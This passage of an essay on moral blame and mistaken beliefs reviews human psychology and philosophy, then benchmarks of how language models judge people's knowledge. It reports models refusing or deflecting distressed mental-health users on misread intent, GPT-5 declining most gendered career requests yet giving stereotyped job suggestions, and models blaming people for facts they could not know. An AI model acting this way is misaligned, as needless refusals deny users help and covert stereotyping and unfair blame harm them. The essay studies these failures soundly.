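The percentages in the last column are modest. They may understate the role of these beliefs, because controlling for ideology also removes any influence the beliefs share with it. They may also overstate the role of facts, because some of the beliefs may not be purely factual. Calling something mistreatment implies that it is wrong, so someone who thinks police officers deserve more respect has a moral reason to rate them as vulnerable to mistreatment. It is also hard to say what evidence would settle whether anyone can harm God.

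A correlation can't show whether the belief led to the judgment, so Womick and colleagues ran an experiment with 506 people. Everyone read about Nicole, a wealthy chief executive who is walking to her car at nightfall when James, a homeless man, asks her for money. She hurries by. Some participants then wrote about how Nicole could be vulnerable, others wrote about how James could be, and a control group wrote nothing.

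Writing about the executive raised ratings of her vulnerability from 2.40 to 2.71 on a five-point scale. It also made her refusal seem less wrong (3.85 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 in the control group). Writing about the homeless man made almost no difference to the wrongness rating (4.38). That half of the experiment hardly tests the theory, because it didn't significantly change how vulnerable he seemed. Most people already thought homeless people were very vulnerable.

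So there is some evidence that beliefs about vulnerability affect moral judgments, but the result could have other explanations. Spending a few minutes thinking about somebody's troubles may create sympathy as well as a belief. Also, a strange man makes the request at the entrance to a garage when it is almost dark. Participants who thought about how she might be harmed could have concluded that she hurried off because she was afraid, and excused her for that reason.

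### Beliefs that come after the judgment

Intuitionists such as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt think people usually feel that something is wrong before they look for reasons. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told 360 people in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive acts with no victim, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as breaches of convention or matters of taste. Most other participants condemned them morally, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did.

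Rottman and Young, who favour the intuitionist side, cite an experiment by Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto that reverses the order of Womick's. People who read an argument that capital punishment is wrong in itself, with no mention of its effects, became more likely to believe that it fails to deter crime. They had apparently adjusted their factual beliefs to suit their new moral view. In another experiment, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people had given to a moral questionnaire. Minutes later, some participants argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

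Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, set out to compare the two views directly. In one study, liberals and conservatives rated how much different considerations matter morally while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In another, they judged an American, Iranian or fictional government that violated a minority's rights. Their judgments did not differ significantly between conditions, which Rampy counts in favour of intuitionism. But someone who thinks facts drive moral judgments could have expected the same result, because how much a consideration matters is mostly a question of values, and violating a minority's rights harms the minority in any country.

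Womick's team tried to rule out after-the-fact reasoning with a quicker measure. They flashed a phrase such as "the rainforest" before a Chinese character and asked people to guess whether the character meant something vulnerable. The guesses correlated moderately (0.31 to 0.45) with the same people's considered ratings, so the ratings were probably not justifications made up on the spot. Still, a quick feeling of sympathy could produce the same guesses. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, think moral judgments can rest on both intuition and perceived harm, because perceiving harm can itself be intuitive. Someone may sense at once that an act hurts a person and condemn it for that reason.

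The experiments show that changing a belief can change a moral judgment, and vice versa. They can't show which came first for someone who has held both for years, and nobody has a good estimate of how many real disagreements would disappear if everyone agreed on the facts. It is easier to tell whether one person's position depends on a factual belief. If a parent becomes convinced that a vaccine is safe and then accepts it, the belief about safety mattered. If the parent immediately finds a new objection, the safety concern may have been a justification for a decision made on other grounds, although some people have several independent reasons.

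### Correspondence bias

When people judge one another, they often overlook that they may disagree about facts. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Correspondence Bias*, gives the example of a stranger who kicks a vending machine. We assume he is an angry person, but when we kick the machine ourselves, we know that the bus was late and that the machine has just kept our money for the second day in a row. Yudkowsky points out that late buses are far more common than people with abnormal tempers. One reader replied that we can reasonably infer more about a stranger's personality than about our own from a single act, because we know less about the stranger. On this view, the mistake is being too confident in the inference.

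The best-known evidence for the bias comes from a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris. Students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what its author really thought. Even when told that an instructor had assigned the position, they inferred that the author leaned that way. Jones and Harris considered this illogical, because the assignment was enough to explain the essay.

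Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that the readers may have reasoned well. An assignment makes an essay likely without making it certain. In an earlier study, only about 67% of students wrote an essay supporting a controversial school policy when a researcher told them to. Suppose d measures how much an author favours Castro and s measures how strongly the situation pushes the author to support him, with negative numbers for opposition. The model gives the probability of a pro-Castro essay as

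P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + d))

Walker and colleagues set s at 2 for an assigned pro-Castro essay, so a neutral author (d = 0) writes it 88% of the time. They assume opinions have a standard deviation of 2.5. An author one standard deviation to the anti-Castro side of neutral would write the essay 38% of the time, and an author one standard deviation to the pro-Castro side would write it 99% of the time. The essay is therefore some evidence that its author likes Castro. It would be almost no evidence only if more than about 98% of neutral people wrote it when told to.

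The model also accounts for a result that the usual explanation does not. In 1982, George Quattrone told readers what an author thought about legalising marijuana and asked whether the experimenters had put pressure on the author. Readers inferred some pressure even when the author already agreed with the essay. People who attributed everything to character would not have done this. In another study, when an author wrote only a weak essay for an assigned position, readers concluded that the author probably opposed it, so they were taking the assignment into account.

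Walker and colleagues chose the model's numbers rather than estimating them from the data. The model's results match the pattern of people's answers, which shows that the direction of the inference is sensible but not that its size is right. The researchers accept that people may misjudge how strong particular pressures are. Their defence also covers only situations that the observer knows about. The readers knew that an instructor had assigned the essay, whereas someone watching a parent refuse a vaccine may not know what the parent has read or heard. An observer who never considers a hidden belief will blame character too much, even if they reason perfectly about everything they can see, as the Bayesian example of the two observers showed.

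### Love for one side, hatred for the other

Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges found a clearer error in 2014, which they called motive attribution asymmetry. They asked American Democrats and Republicans, and Israelis and Palestinians, why each side took part in their conflict. People tended to say their own side acted more out of love for its members than hatred for its opponents, and said the reverse about the other side.

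Walker's defence doesn't work here. If Democrats say they act mainly out of love, and Republicans say Democrats act mainly out of hatred, at least one group is wrong. Israelis who showed more of this asymmetry were also more pessimistic about a compromise. This is understandable, since it is easier to negotiate with opponents who want to protect their own families than with opponents who want to hurt you.

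In the last of their five studies, the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurate answers about the other party, and the asymmetry shrank. Perhaps people can judge their opponents more fairly when they have a reason to try. Or perhaps some participants already knew that their hostile answers were inaccurate but enjoyed giving them when no money was at stake.

### What might the other person believe?

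In a second essay, *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?*, Yudkowsky extends the point about late buses, advising that when someone does something terrible, we should first ask what they might believe about their situation that would make the act less bizarre. His reason is probabilistic rather than moral, because few people have dispositions far outside the normal range, so an explanation that needs such a disposition starts out unlikely.

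Yudkowsky's example is the hijackers of September 11th, 2001. He argues that they saw themselves as heroes and died for what they thought was right, although it was popular to say that they hated freedom, and that with a different upbringing they might have become police officers. He adds that this doesn't make their beliefs true or their acts justified, or mean that the passengers of United Flight 93 should have let them carry on.

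The advice is good as a first step, but the argument from probability overlooks that unusual beliefs are improbable too. If a certain belief and a certain value are each held by one person in a thousand, then, other things being equal, the belief is no more likely than the value to explain an act. A belief is the more likely explanation when it is common where the person lives, because people readily pick up factual claims from those around them. An observer who knows nothing about the person's community has less reason to prefer explanations based on belief.

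People who see themselves as heroes can also have bad values. A man who thinks the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter may be proud of how he treats them. The September 11 hijackers presumably had false beliefs about America and about what God wanted, but they also thought it acceptable to kill thousands of office workers. Correcting their beliefs about American policy might not have changed that view.

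### Beliefs that people want to hold

Asking what someone believes doesn't reveal how they came to believe it. The mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford gave an example in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows it is old and has often needed repairs, and he worries that he should have it overhauled at great expense. He talks himself out of his doubts by recalling all the voyages it has survived and trusting in Providence. He watches it leave without worry, and collects the insurance money when it sinks.

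The shipowner sincerely believed that the ship was safe. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths anyway, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. His false belief came partly from his values. If he had cared more about the passengers and less about the cost, he would have ordered an inspection.

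In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found that people sometimes feel justified in holding a belief they think is morally good, even when they think the evidence for it is lacking. They asked 122 people in one study and 225 in another about propositions such as whether God exists or whether people get what they deserve. In later studies, people whose moral concerns had biased their reasoning noticed the influence and approved of it. These findings are an exception to what many psychologists have assumed, which is that people can keep a biased belief only if they don't notice the bias, much as Clifford's shipowner has to stifle his doubts.

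Someone who believes a claim because doubting it would be disrespectful or disloyal may already know that the evidence is thin, so offering more evidence may not persuade them. Their motive also makes it harder to decide how much to blame them. A woman who refuses to believe that her brother is a thief may be irrational, but her motive is loyalty, while the shipowner's was money.

### Culpable ignorance

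Most people would excuse a nurse who harms a patient with a drug that the manufacturer had mislabelled, and blame one who never looked at the label. Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), argues that this ordinary view leads to a surprising conclusion:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if it resulted from something earlier for which they were to blame, such as a failure to check.
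3. If they didn't realise that the earlier failure was wrong, they were ignorant then too, and the first step applies again.
4. Blame must therefore trace back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong.

Such moments are rarer than we tend to assume. The careless nurse may never have thought "I ought to check this label, but I won't". In the early 2000s, Gideon Rosen argued that we can hardly ever be confident that someone deserves blame, because we can hardly ever be sure that a wrong act goes back to one the person knew was wrong.

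Rosen also applies the argument to moral ignorance. He describes a slaveholder in the ancient Near East, where nearly everyone took slavery for granted. The man knows that his slaves suffer, but it has never occurred to him that owning them is wrong. Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him if he thought about morality as carefully as anyone could have expected and still failed to see this.

Elizabeth Harman disagrees in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). In her view, people are to blame for wrong acts that come from caring too little about what matters morally, even if they don't realise the acts are wrong. This explains why factual ignorance usually excuses more readily. The nurse with the mislabelled drug could care about her patient as much as she should and still make the same mistake. The slaveholder knows what he is doing to other people but doesn't see it as a reason to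 stop, so his ignorance is hard to separate from a lack of concern for them.

A defender of Rosen can reply that the slaveholder didn't choose his upbringing, and that most of us would probably have shared his view with the same upbringing. Harman can accept this and still blame him, because on her account people can be blamed for a lack of concern they didn't choose. William FitzPatrick takes a middle position. He denies that blame must go back to a knowing wrong, and thinks it depends on whether we could reasonably have expected the person to know better. On his view, someone who stays ignorant through laziness or arrogance has no excuse, even if they never noticed when they should have looked harder.

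The dispute matters less for many factual errors. Take a parent who asks doctors, reads what they can find, reaches the wrong conclusion and refuses a vaccine. Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse the parent because the parent never knowingly did wrong. Harman would excuse the parent because the parent cares enough about the child. Harman would disagree with Zimmerman and Rosen about a parent who understands that a disease causes a child terrible pain and sees nothing wrong with allowing it.

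Factual ignorance doesn't always excuse, however. Some slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved felt less pain than others did. Taken at face value, this belief would make their conduct look less cruel, but it was convenient for them, and they saw evidence against it every day. Like the shipowner, they may have believed it because they didn't want to know the truth.

### Bad values and feigned beliefs

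Some people do want to hurt others, and many more are indifferent to harm that profits them. Yudkowsky himself accepts that true psychopaths exist, though he thinks they are rare. People with bad motives also have a reason to claim that they made an innocent mistake. American tobacco companies publicly disputed for decades that smoking causes disease. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had known it does and had deceived the public. Someone who believed the companies were sincerely mistaken would have tried to persuade them with evidence they already had.

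One way to detect a feigned belief is to see whether people act on it when they have something to lose if they are wrong. A parent who refuses a vaccine for their own child probably believes it is dangerous. We would be more inclined to think the shipowner was sincere if he had sent his family on the same voyage.

Political beliefs are harder to check in this way, because a voter who is wrong about the economy rarely suffers for the error. John Bullock and colleagues therefore added a financial incentive in experiments published in 2015. Democrats and Republicans gave very different answers to factual questions whose answers favoured one party, but the gap shrank sharply when the researchers paid for correct answers and for admitting "don't know". Some of the apparent disagreement about facts had been a way of expressing support for a party.

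## Do models judge people by what those people believed?

A sincere false belief usually affects how much we blame someone for acting on it. Psychologists have measured this effect in people, and researchers have since tested whether language models show it too. The results seem contradictory, with some models criticising people for ignoring facts they had no way of knowing and others excusing ignorance more readily than people do.

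### Sugar or poison

In 2007 Liane Young and colleagues gave people short stories that independently varied what a character believed and what happened. In one, Grace and a friend are touring a chemical plant. Grace goes to make coffee, her friend asks for sugar, and Grace adds white powder from a container next to the machine.

| | The powder is sugar, and the friend is fine | The powder is toxic, and the friend dies |
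|---|---|---|
| The label says "sugar", and Grace believes it | No harm | Accidental harm |
| The label says "toxic", and Grace believes it | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

The most informative comparison is between accidental and attempted harm. Someone who judged only by outcomes would think the accident was worse, because the friend dies, while someone who judged by beliefs would think the attempt was worse, because Grace expected to kill her friend. As in the Sally-Anne test, the two ways of judging give different answers only when the character's belief is false.

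Participants condemned the attempted poisoning more than the accidental one. The outcome still had some influence, because they judged the accident more harshly than the version with neither intent to harm nor harm. The right temporoparietal junction, which responds to false beliefs, was active in all four versions and most active for the attempted poisoning.

Grace has an unusually good excuse because she relied on a label that almost anyone would have trusted. There is no question of whether she should have known better. Most people in her position would also have made the same mistake, which makes it easier to forgive than a belief that the observer finds strange.

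### Early comparisons with people

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first large comparison of models with people, is now mainly of historical interest. It uses 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, with 25 yes-or-no answers from people for each story. Most of the stories ask whether someone caused an outcome. In one, Billy climbs onto a merry-go-round horse that Suzy is already riding, although he isn't allowed to, and their combined weight breaks it. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break.

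Some of these stories varied whether the person knew that they were breaking a rule or doing something abnormal. Earlier psychological research had found that people judge someone more harshly for knowingly causing a foreseeable harm than for causing it in ignorance. Nie and colleagues measured the influence of each such factor as a difference between two averages:

effect of awareness = P(yes | the person was aware) − P(yes | the person was unaware)

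If a model's effect is closer to zero than people's, it gives too little weight to what the person knew.

The models' answers did not match people's well. GPT-4, the best of them, gave the same answer as people (yes, no or ambiguous) for 43.1% of the stories about causes. A version of GPT-3.5 did so for only 37.8%, although it could tell whether a character was aware in 97.2% of the relevant extracts. This suggests the model could recognise what someone knew without giving it the weight that people do. But the stories varied in other ways, such as the order of events, so the mismatch could have other causes.

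*MoCa* has a more serious limitation as a test of blame. Its 62 moral dilemmas ask whether an action is permissible and do not vary what the agent knew, so they show little about whether models would forgive someone like Grace.

In 2024 Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated eight psychological experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and two other models. GPT-4 came closest to people's answers. Even when models' answers correlated strongly with people's, the effects tended to be larger in the models, partly because the models' answers varied less. Such a model could follow the human pattern in judging accidents but still be too forgiving or too harsh.

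### Knowing that Mary does not know

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use what they infer about a person's knowledge when they judge that person's actions. In one of their 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what she sees or thinks, so a model has to work out that nobody can see into a closed can. It then answers three questions:

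1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which appears in a later version of the paper.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
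| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the character did not know the hidden fact, yet it got the judgment wrong in about 85% of the stories. That is far worse than chance, so the model was systematically judging people by facts they didn't have. Progress since then has been uneven. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o but still worse than chance, and o1 did much worse than o1-preview, the early version of the same model.

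One of GPT-4o's answers shows how the error can happen. In the scenario, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside towards a community garden, and GPT-4o was asked what her neighbour will do. Its step-by-step answer gave safety as the neighbour's main concern and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. The answer did not address how the neighbour could have found out about the snake.

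The question about reasonableness is more ambiguous. A model could take "Was that reasonable?" to mean "Is it a good idea to buy mouldy crisps?", much as models on the KaBLE benchmark checked a user's claim when asked about the user's belief. This may explain the low scores on reasonableness, but it can't explain the errors about behaviour. Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than models did.

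Telling models in general terms to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped. Asking them to think step by step raised accuracy on reasonableness to between 35% and 39% in the three models that the researchers tried this with. The most effective method was to include the model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt:

| Model | Reasonableness, no reminder | Reasonableness, with reminder |
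|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 25.8% |

Claude evidently had the information it needed and could use it when the prompt made its relevance obvious. The other two models often judged the action unreasonable even when their context included their own statement that the person didn't know.

High scores on this test are harder to interpret than low ones. Every character in *SimpleToM* lacks the key information, so the right answer is always that the action was reasonable, and a program that always gave that answer would score 100%. Stories in which Mary notices the mould and buys the crisps anyway would show whether a high-scoring model considers what she knew or calls every action reasonable.

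Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the same stories to three small open models. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B judged only 3.1% of the actions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 42.2% when the prompt included worked examples from other kinds of scenario, but the researchers point out that the examples might simply have shown the model which answer tends to be right.

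Better predictions did not always lead to fairer judgments. When Llama 3.1 8B saw an answered question from the same group of stories, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Gu and colleagues had measured 54.6% on reasonableness for the same model without help, so the figures depend on the method. Saxena and colleagues warn that if an institution used a system with this weakness to assess people's conduct, the system could penalise them for outcomes they could not have foreseen. Neither team tested the leading models of 2026.

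### Patients who did not know the risk

Models were much more forgiving in a study of health care. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients who need the same kidney transplant. They are alike except that, before the diagnosis, Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs, habits that can contribute to kidney failure. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. They compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study.

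In one version of the story, the patients had known about the risk. In another, they had not known but could easily have found out, and most people in their community knew. In a third, they had no easy access to the information, and most people around them were also unaware. The table shows average agreement with three statements about Patient B, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

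| Statement | Models, patient knew | Models, patient had no easy access | People, average of all three versions | People, largest difference between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour | 6.38 | 3.87 | 5.95 | 0.03 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 5.17 | 0.41 |
| At fault for not getting the kidney | 3.82 | 1.45 | 4.84 | 0.61 |

The models' average rating for fault across all three versions was 2.90, compared with 4.84 for people. But the statement about fault presupposes that a doctor gave the kidney to Patient A because of Patient B's behaviour. Someone who thinks that decision is unfair might reject the statement even if they blame Patient B for the illness. The models did consider the decision unfair (5.61 on the same scale, compared with 3.90 for people).

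The question about responsibility for the kidney failure measures blame more cleanly. When the patient had known the risk, the models' ratings were close to people's average, so most of the overall gap between models and people came from how the models rated patients who had not known.

People's ratings, by contrast, barely depended on what the patient had known. This is surprising, because beliefs mattered a great deal in the experiment with Grace. Perhaps people doubt that a heavy drinker could be unaware of any danger, or they disapprove of drinking whatever its effect on the kidneys. The human answers are not necessarily the right standard, since responding more strongly to ignorance, as the models did, seems easier to defend than ignoring it.

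Three differences may explain why models were so forgiving here and so harsh in *SimpleToM*. The kidney stories state what the patient knew, whereas *SimpleToM* leaves the model to infer it and to realise that it matters. Claude's improvement with a reminder suggests that this difference is important. In Ackerman's game, models likewise acted much more sensibly when they received a list of what each player believed. Hosseini and colleagues also tested newer models and asked about illness, a subject on which developers may have trained models to avoid blaming people. No experiment has separated these explanations.

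The models' judgments differed little between patients who knew the risk and patients who could easily have found out. This resembles FitzPatrick's view of culpable ignorance. But the patients who could easily have found out also lived in a community where most people knew. The models might have assigned them responsibility for ignoring available information or for failing to share a common belief. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need a case in which the patient has no access to the information but most of the community does.

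In three further versions, Patient B was misinformed rather than just uninformed. A third party, another person or an AI agent had told the patient that the behaviour did not create a risk of kidney failure. The models rated these patients almost exactly like patients with no easy access to the information, and the source of the bad advice made little difference. The stories leave out whether the patients had reason to doubt the advice or could have checked it, so it is unclear whether the models would be as lenient towards someone who trusted a poor source over a good one. The human study had no misinformed patients for comparison.

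Blame also had little effect on how the models treated the patients. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, while the models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials. A follow-up examined the written reasoning of five models. When they rated the patient highly responsible but still chose to decide at random, they nearly always acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Deciding at random was less common (64%) when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, but it was still the most common answer.

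### What a model infers about its user

An assistant rarely rates how much its user is to blame. Its judgment is more likely to show in what it recommends, how suspicious it sounds or whether it answers. Researchers can study these judgments more directly by using a model's activations to decode what it has inferred about the user, much as belief probes decode what characters in stories believe.

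One approach is to train a second language model to read the activations and describe the user in words. Dami Choi and colleagues at the AI research lab Transluce developed such a decoder in November 2025. It can answer open-ended questions, so researchers don't have to list every possible inference in advance. But language models are good at guessing, so some of the description may come from the decoder's own assumptions about such a user rather than from the activations.

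*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* uses a fixed list of 13 attributes instead, including the user's continent, gender, education and trust in AI. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers show a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. They vary the order of the options and record the average probability the model gives to each answer.
2. They take the model's activations at the end of the conversation and compress them into just 128 numbers.
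3. A second copy of the model receives the questions and those 128 numbers, but not the conversation.
4. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives nearly the same answers as the first.

If b is the first copy's probability for an answer and b̂ is the second copy's, training minimises

loss = Σ b × log(b / b̂)

with the sum taken over the possible answers. The loss is zero when the two copies agree exactly. Since the second copy never sees the conversation, the 128 numbers must carry what the first copy inferred about the user. Simple probes can then read each attribute from them.

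The researchers tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compressing the activations to 128 numbers reduced the probes' accuracy only slightly. The training data made a larger difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on users who stated their attributes had an F₁ score of 0.99 (1 is perfect) when other users did the same, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes on the 128 numbers scored 0.67 on natural conversations. A decoder that works only when users describe themselves would miss most of what a model infers in ordinary use.

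These scores measure how well the decoder recovers the model's opinion of the user, which may be wrong. They also depend on the multiple-choice questions, because a model that has to choose an answer may give a guess it would never have acted on in the conversation.

There is evidence that models act on some of their inferences. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on four open models to detect a user's gender, race and class. In the conversations used to train the probes, users also mentioned people with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour, so the probes had to identify the model's representation of the user rather than of someone else.

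The probes also worked when users gave only indirect clues. In one Qwen model, after a user named their occupation, the strength of the signal for "woman" closely followed the percentage of US workers in that job who are women (a correlation of 0.87). In the same study, GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when it had only a note of the sports a user liked, it suggested stereotypically male jobs more often to users who liked sports typically played by men.

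GPT-5 therefore avoided stating a stereotype explicitly but apparently used it unprompted. A model could treat unusual beliefs the same way, saying that a vaccine-refusing parent probably means well while giving them more guarded advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied demographic groups rather than beliefs, so this remains to be tested.

### Requests that look risky

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* also found that what a model infers about a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request. A mistaken inference could therefore deny an innocent person help, and people who seek emotional support from chatbots may be especially at risk. Someone who writes "I can't go on like this" may be thinking of suicide or of leaving a job.

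In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. The researchers count a reply as a refusal when the model declines openly or steers the conversation elsewhere, if the reply doesn't meet the user's expectations.

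Both groups read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both near the midpoint, but opinions within each group varied widely. Participants rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49), perhaps because a refusal that hurts at first can still lead someone to a better source of help. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions came from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly record bad experiences.

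The researchers concluded from the interviews that a user's experience of a refusal begins with their expectations and continues after the conversation ends. Recognising the user's intent is one part of that experience. Participants recommended what the researchers call "collaborative and tiered intent recognition", in which the system works out with the user what they mean instead of deciding alone. Asking "Are you thinking about harming yourself, or about leaving your job?" would take little effort and could prevent the system from mistaking one for the other.

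Mistaking a distressed user for someone at risk is different from thinking they have bad values. But in both this case and that of the parent who refuses a vaccine, it is better to ask the person than to guess.

### How to test the link between unusual beliefs and bad values

None of these studies directly tests whether models attribute bad values to people because of their unusual factual beliefs. The closest is Hosseini and colleagues' comparison of informed and misinformed patients, in which a false belief reduced the blame models assigned. *SimpleToM* is less direct, because its characters make ordinary mistakes. It also has models judge whether an action was reasonable, and a model can judge that Mary was unreasonable to buy the crisps without judging her to be a bad person. *MoCa* and Almeida's experiments provide only background on how models make moral judgments.

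The research on users is indirect for a different reason. It shows that models infer who their users are and what those users intend, and that these inferences can affect the help the models give, but not that an unusual belief about medicine or history changes the inferences.

Researchers could test this directly with the example of the parent who refuses a vaccine. They would vary whether the parent thinks the vaccine is harmful and whether that belief is common or rare where the parent lives, then ask the model how much the parent cares about the child. They would also need cases where the parent refuses a vaccine they know is safe, to detect a model that rates every parent as caring.

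In the earlier vaccine example, a refusal was stronger evidence of indifference when few people nearby shared the belief. But once the model knows that this parent sincerely holds the belief, Bayes' rule implies that how rare the belief is should make no difference, provided that caring and indifferent parents are equally likely to hold it. Under that assumption, a model that still rated the parent as less caring when the belief was rare would be treating an unusual belief as a sign of bad values.

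## Does representing a user's mistaken belief lead to better help?

People ask for what they think will solve their problem. If they have misunderstood the problem, an assistant can do what they ask and leave them no better off. An assistant that inferred what they believed might do better, but only if it inferred correctly and changed its help accordingly, which takes functional theory of mind.

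### Reinstalling a package that is already there

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer whose program stops with the message "ModuleNotFoundError". He concludes that a software package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. He already has the package, but his program is running in a different Python environment, a separate workspace with its own packages. Reinstalling the package won't fix the error. To help, the agent has to see why he made the request, check which environment is active and switch to the right one.

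BASIS is a benchmark of 390 cases in which a request rests on a mistaken belief. The cases cover personal preferences (120), education (100), software engineering (100) and culture (70). In one culture case, a Western cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as he would instant miso. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it mix. GPT-5 told him that sesame paste doesn't dissolve that way and suggested another method.

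The model sees what the user saw and what the user asked for, and in some tests also five or ten turns of interaction. It has to infer the user's belief, infer relevant facts about the user (such as their expertise), and propose a solution. Ruan and colleagues describe the inference about belief with Bayes' rule:

P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) × P(b | o, g)

Here b is the belief, o is what the user observed, g is the request and τ is the interaction so far. Without any interaction, the model can use only the last term, the probability that someone who saw that error and made that request holds a given belief. The formula describes the task, not what happens inside the models.

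The researchers compared two ways of prompting. In the separate condition, a model answered three prompts, about the user's belief, the user's background and the solution. The solution prompt did not mention beliefs, and the model could not see its other answers when responding to it. In the guided condition, one prompt asked the model to infer the belief and background and then use them in its solution. The table gives solution scores out of 100, averaged over the four subjects.

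| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, with ten turns of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

The guided prompt helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B most, with average gains of 13.04 and 11.61 points. Every model improved on average, though Claude's score on the preference cases fell from 31.9 to 27.5.

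Ten turns of interaction raised scores much more than the guided prompt did. Users may reveal more of what they think over ten turns, but the extra turns also contain more evidence about the problem itself, which a model could use without understanding the user any better. The researchers did not run the separate condition with ten turns, so it is unclear whether a reminder to consider the user's belief still helps by then.

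### Does the gain come from the belief?

Ruan and colleagues also tried a general instruction to reason step by step, because a prompt that makes a model write more before it answers could help with almost any problem. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.0, barely more than in the separate condition, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7. General step-by-step reasoning therefore explains little of the gain.

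In another test, giving models the user's actual belief and background usually improved the solutions. When the belief and background came from some other case, every model's average score fell below the baseline. An assistant that attributes the wrong belief to its user can evidently do worse than one that doesn't consider the user's beliefs.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for identifying the belief and background as well as for solving the problem. Its average solution score with ten turns of interaction rose from 31.6 to 41.1. It improved by nine points on the culture cases even though its training data contained none, so some of what it learned carried over to a new subject.

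The model may have learned to treat every request as suspect. All 390 cases in BASIS contain a mistaken belief, so always doing so would give it an advantage. BASIS needs cases in which the user is right, such as a programmer whose package really is missing, for the same reason that false-belief stories need true-belief controls.

The grading also favours the guided condition. The instructions for writing the marking checklists require a model to refute the user's misconception explicitly, so an agent that fixed the error by switching to the right environment without comment would lose marks. Models given the guided prompt have to spell out what the user believes, which probably also makes them more likely to say that the belief is wrong, and some of the gain may come from this.

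One AI model wrote the users' beliefs and requests, another wrote the checklists, and Qwen3.8-27B graded the answers, including its own. Human experts who graded a sample of 300 agreed with 83% of its solution scores, so it seems to have applied the checklists much as people would. But no real users received the solutions.

### Real coding sessions

Ruan and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in SWE-Chat, a collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents. Software engineers examined 100 sessions and judged that 47 began with a flawed instruction. Following the instruction literally would not have been enough in any of those 47.

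| What the agent did | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
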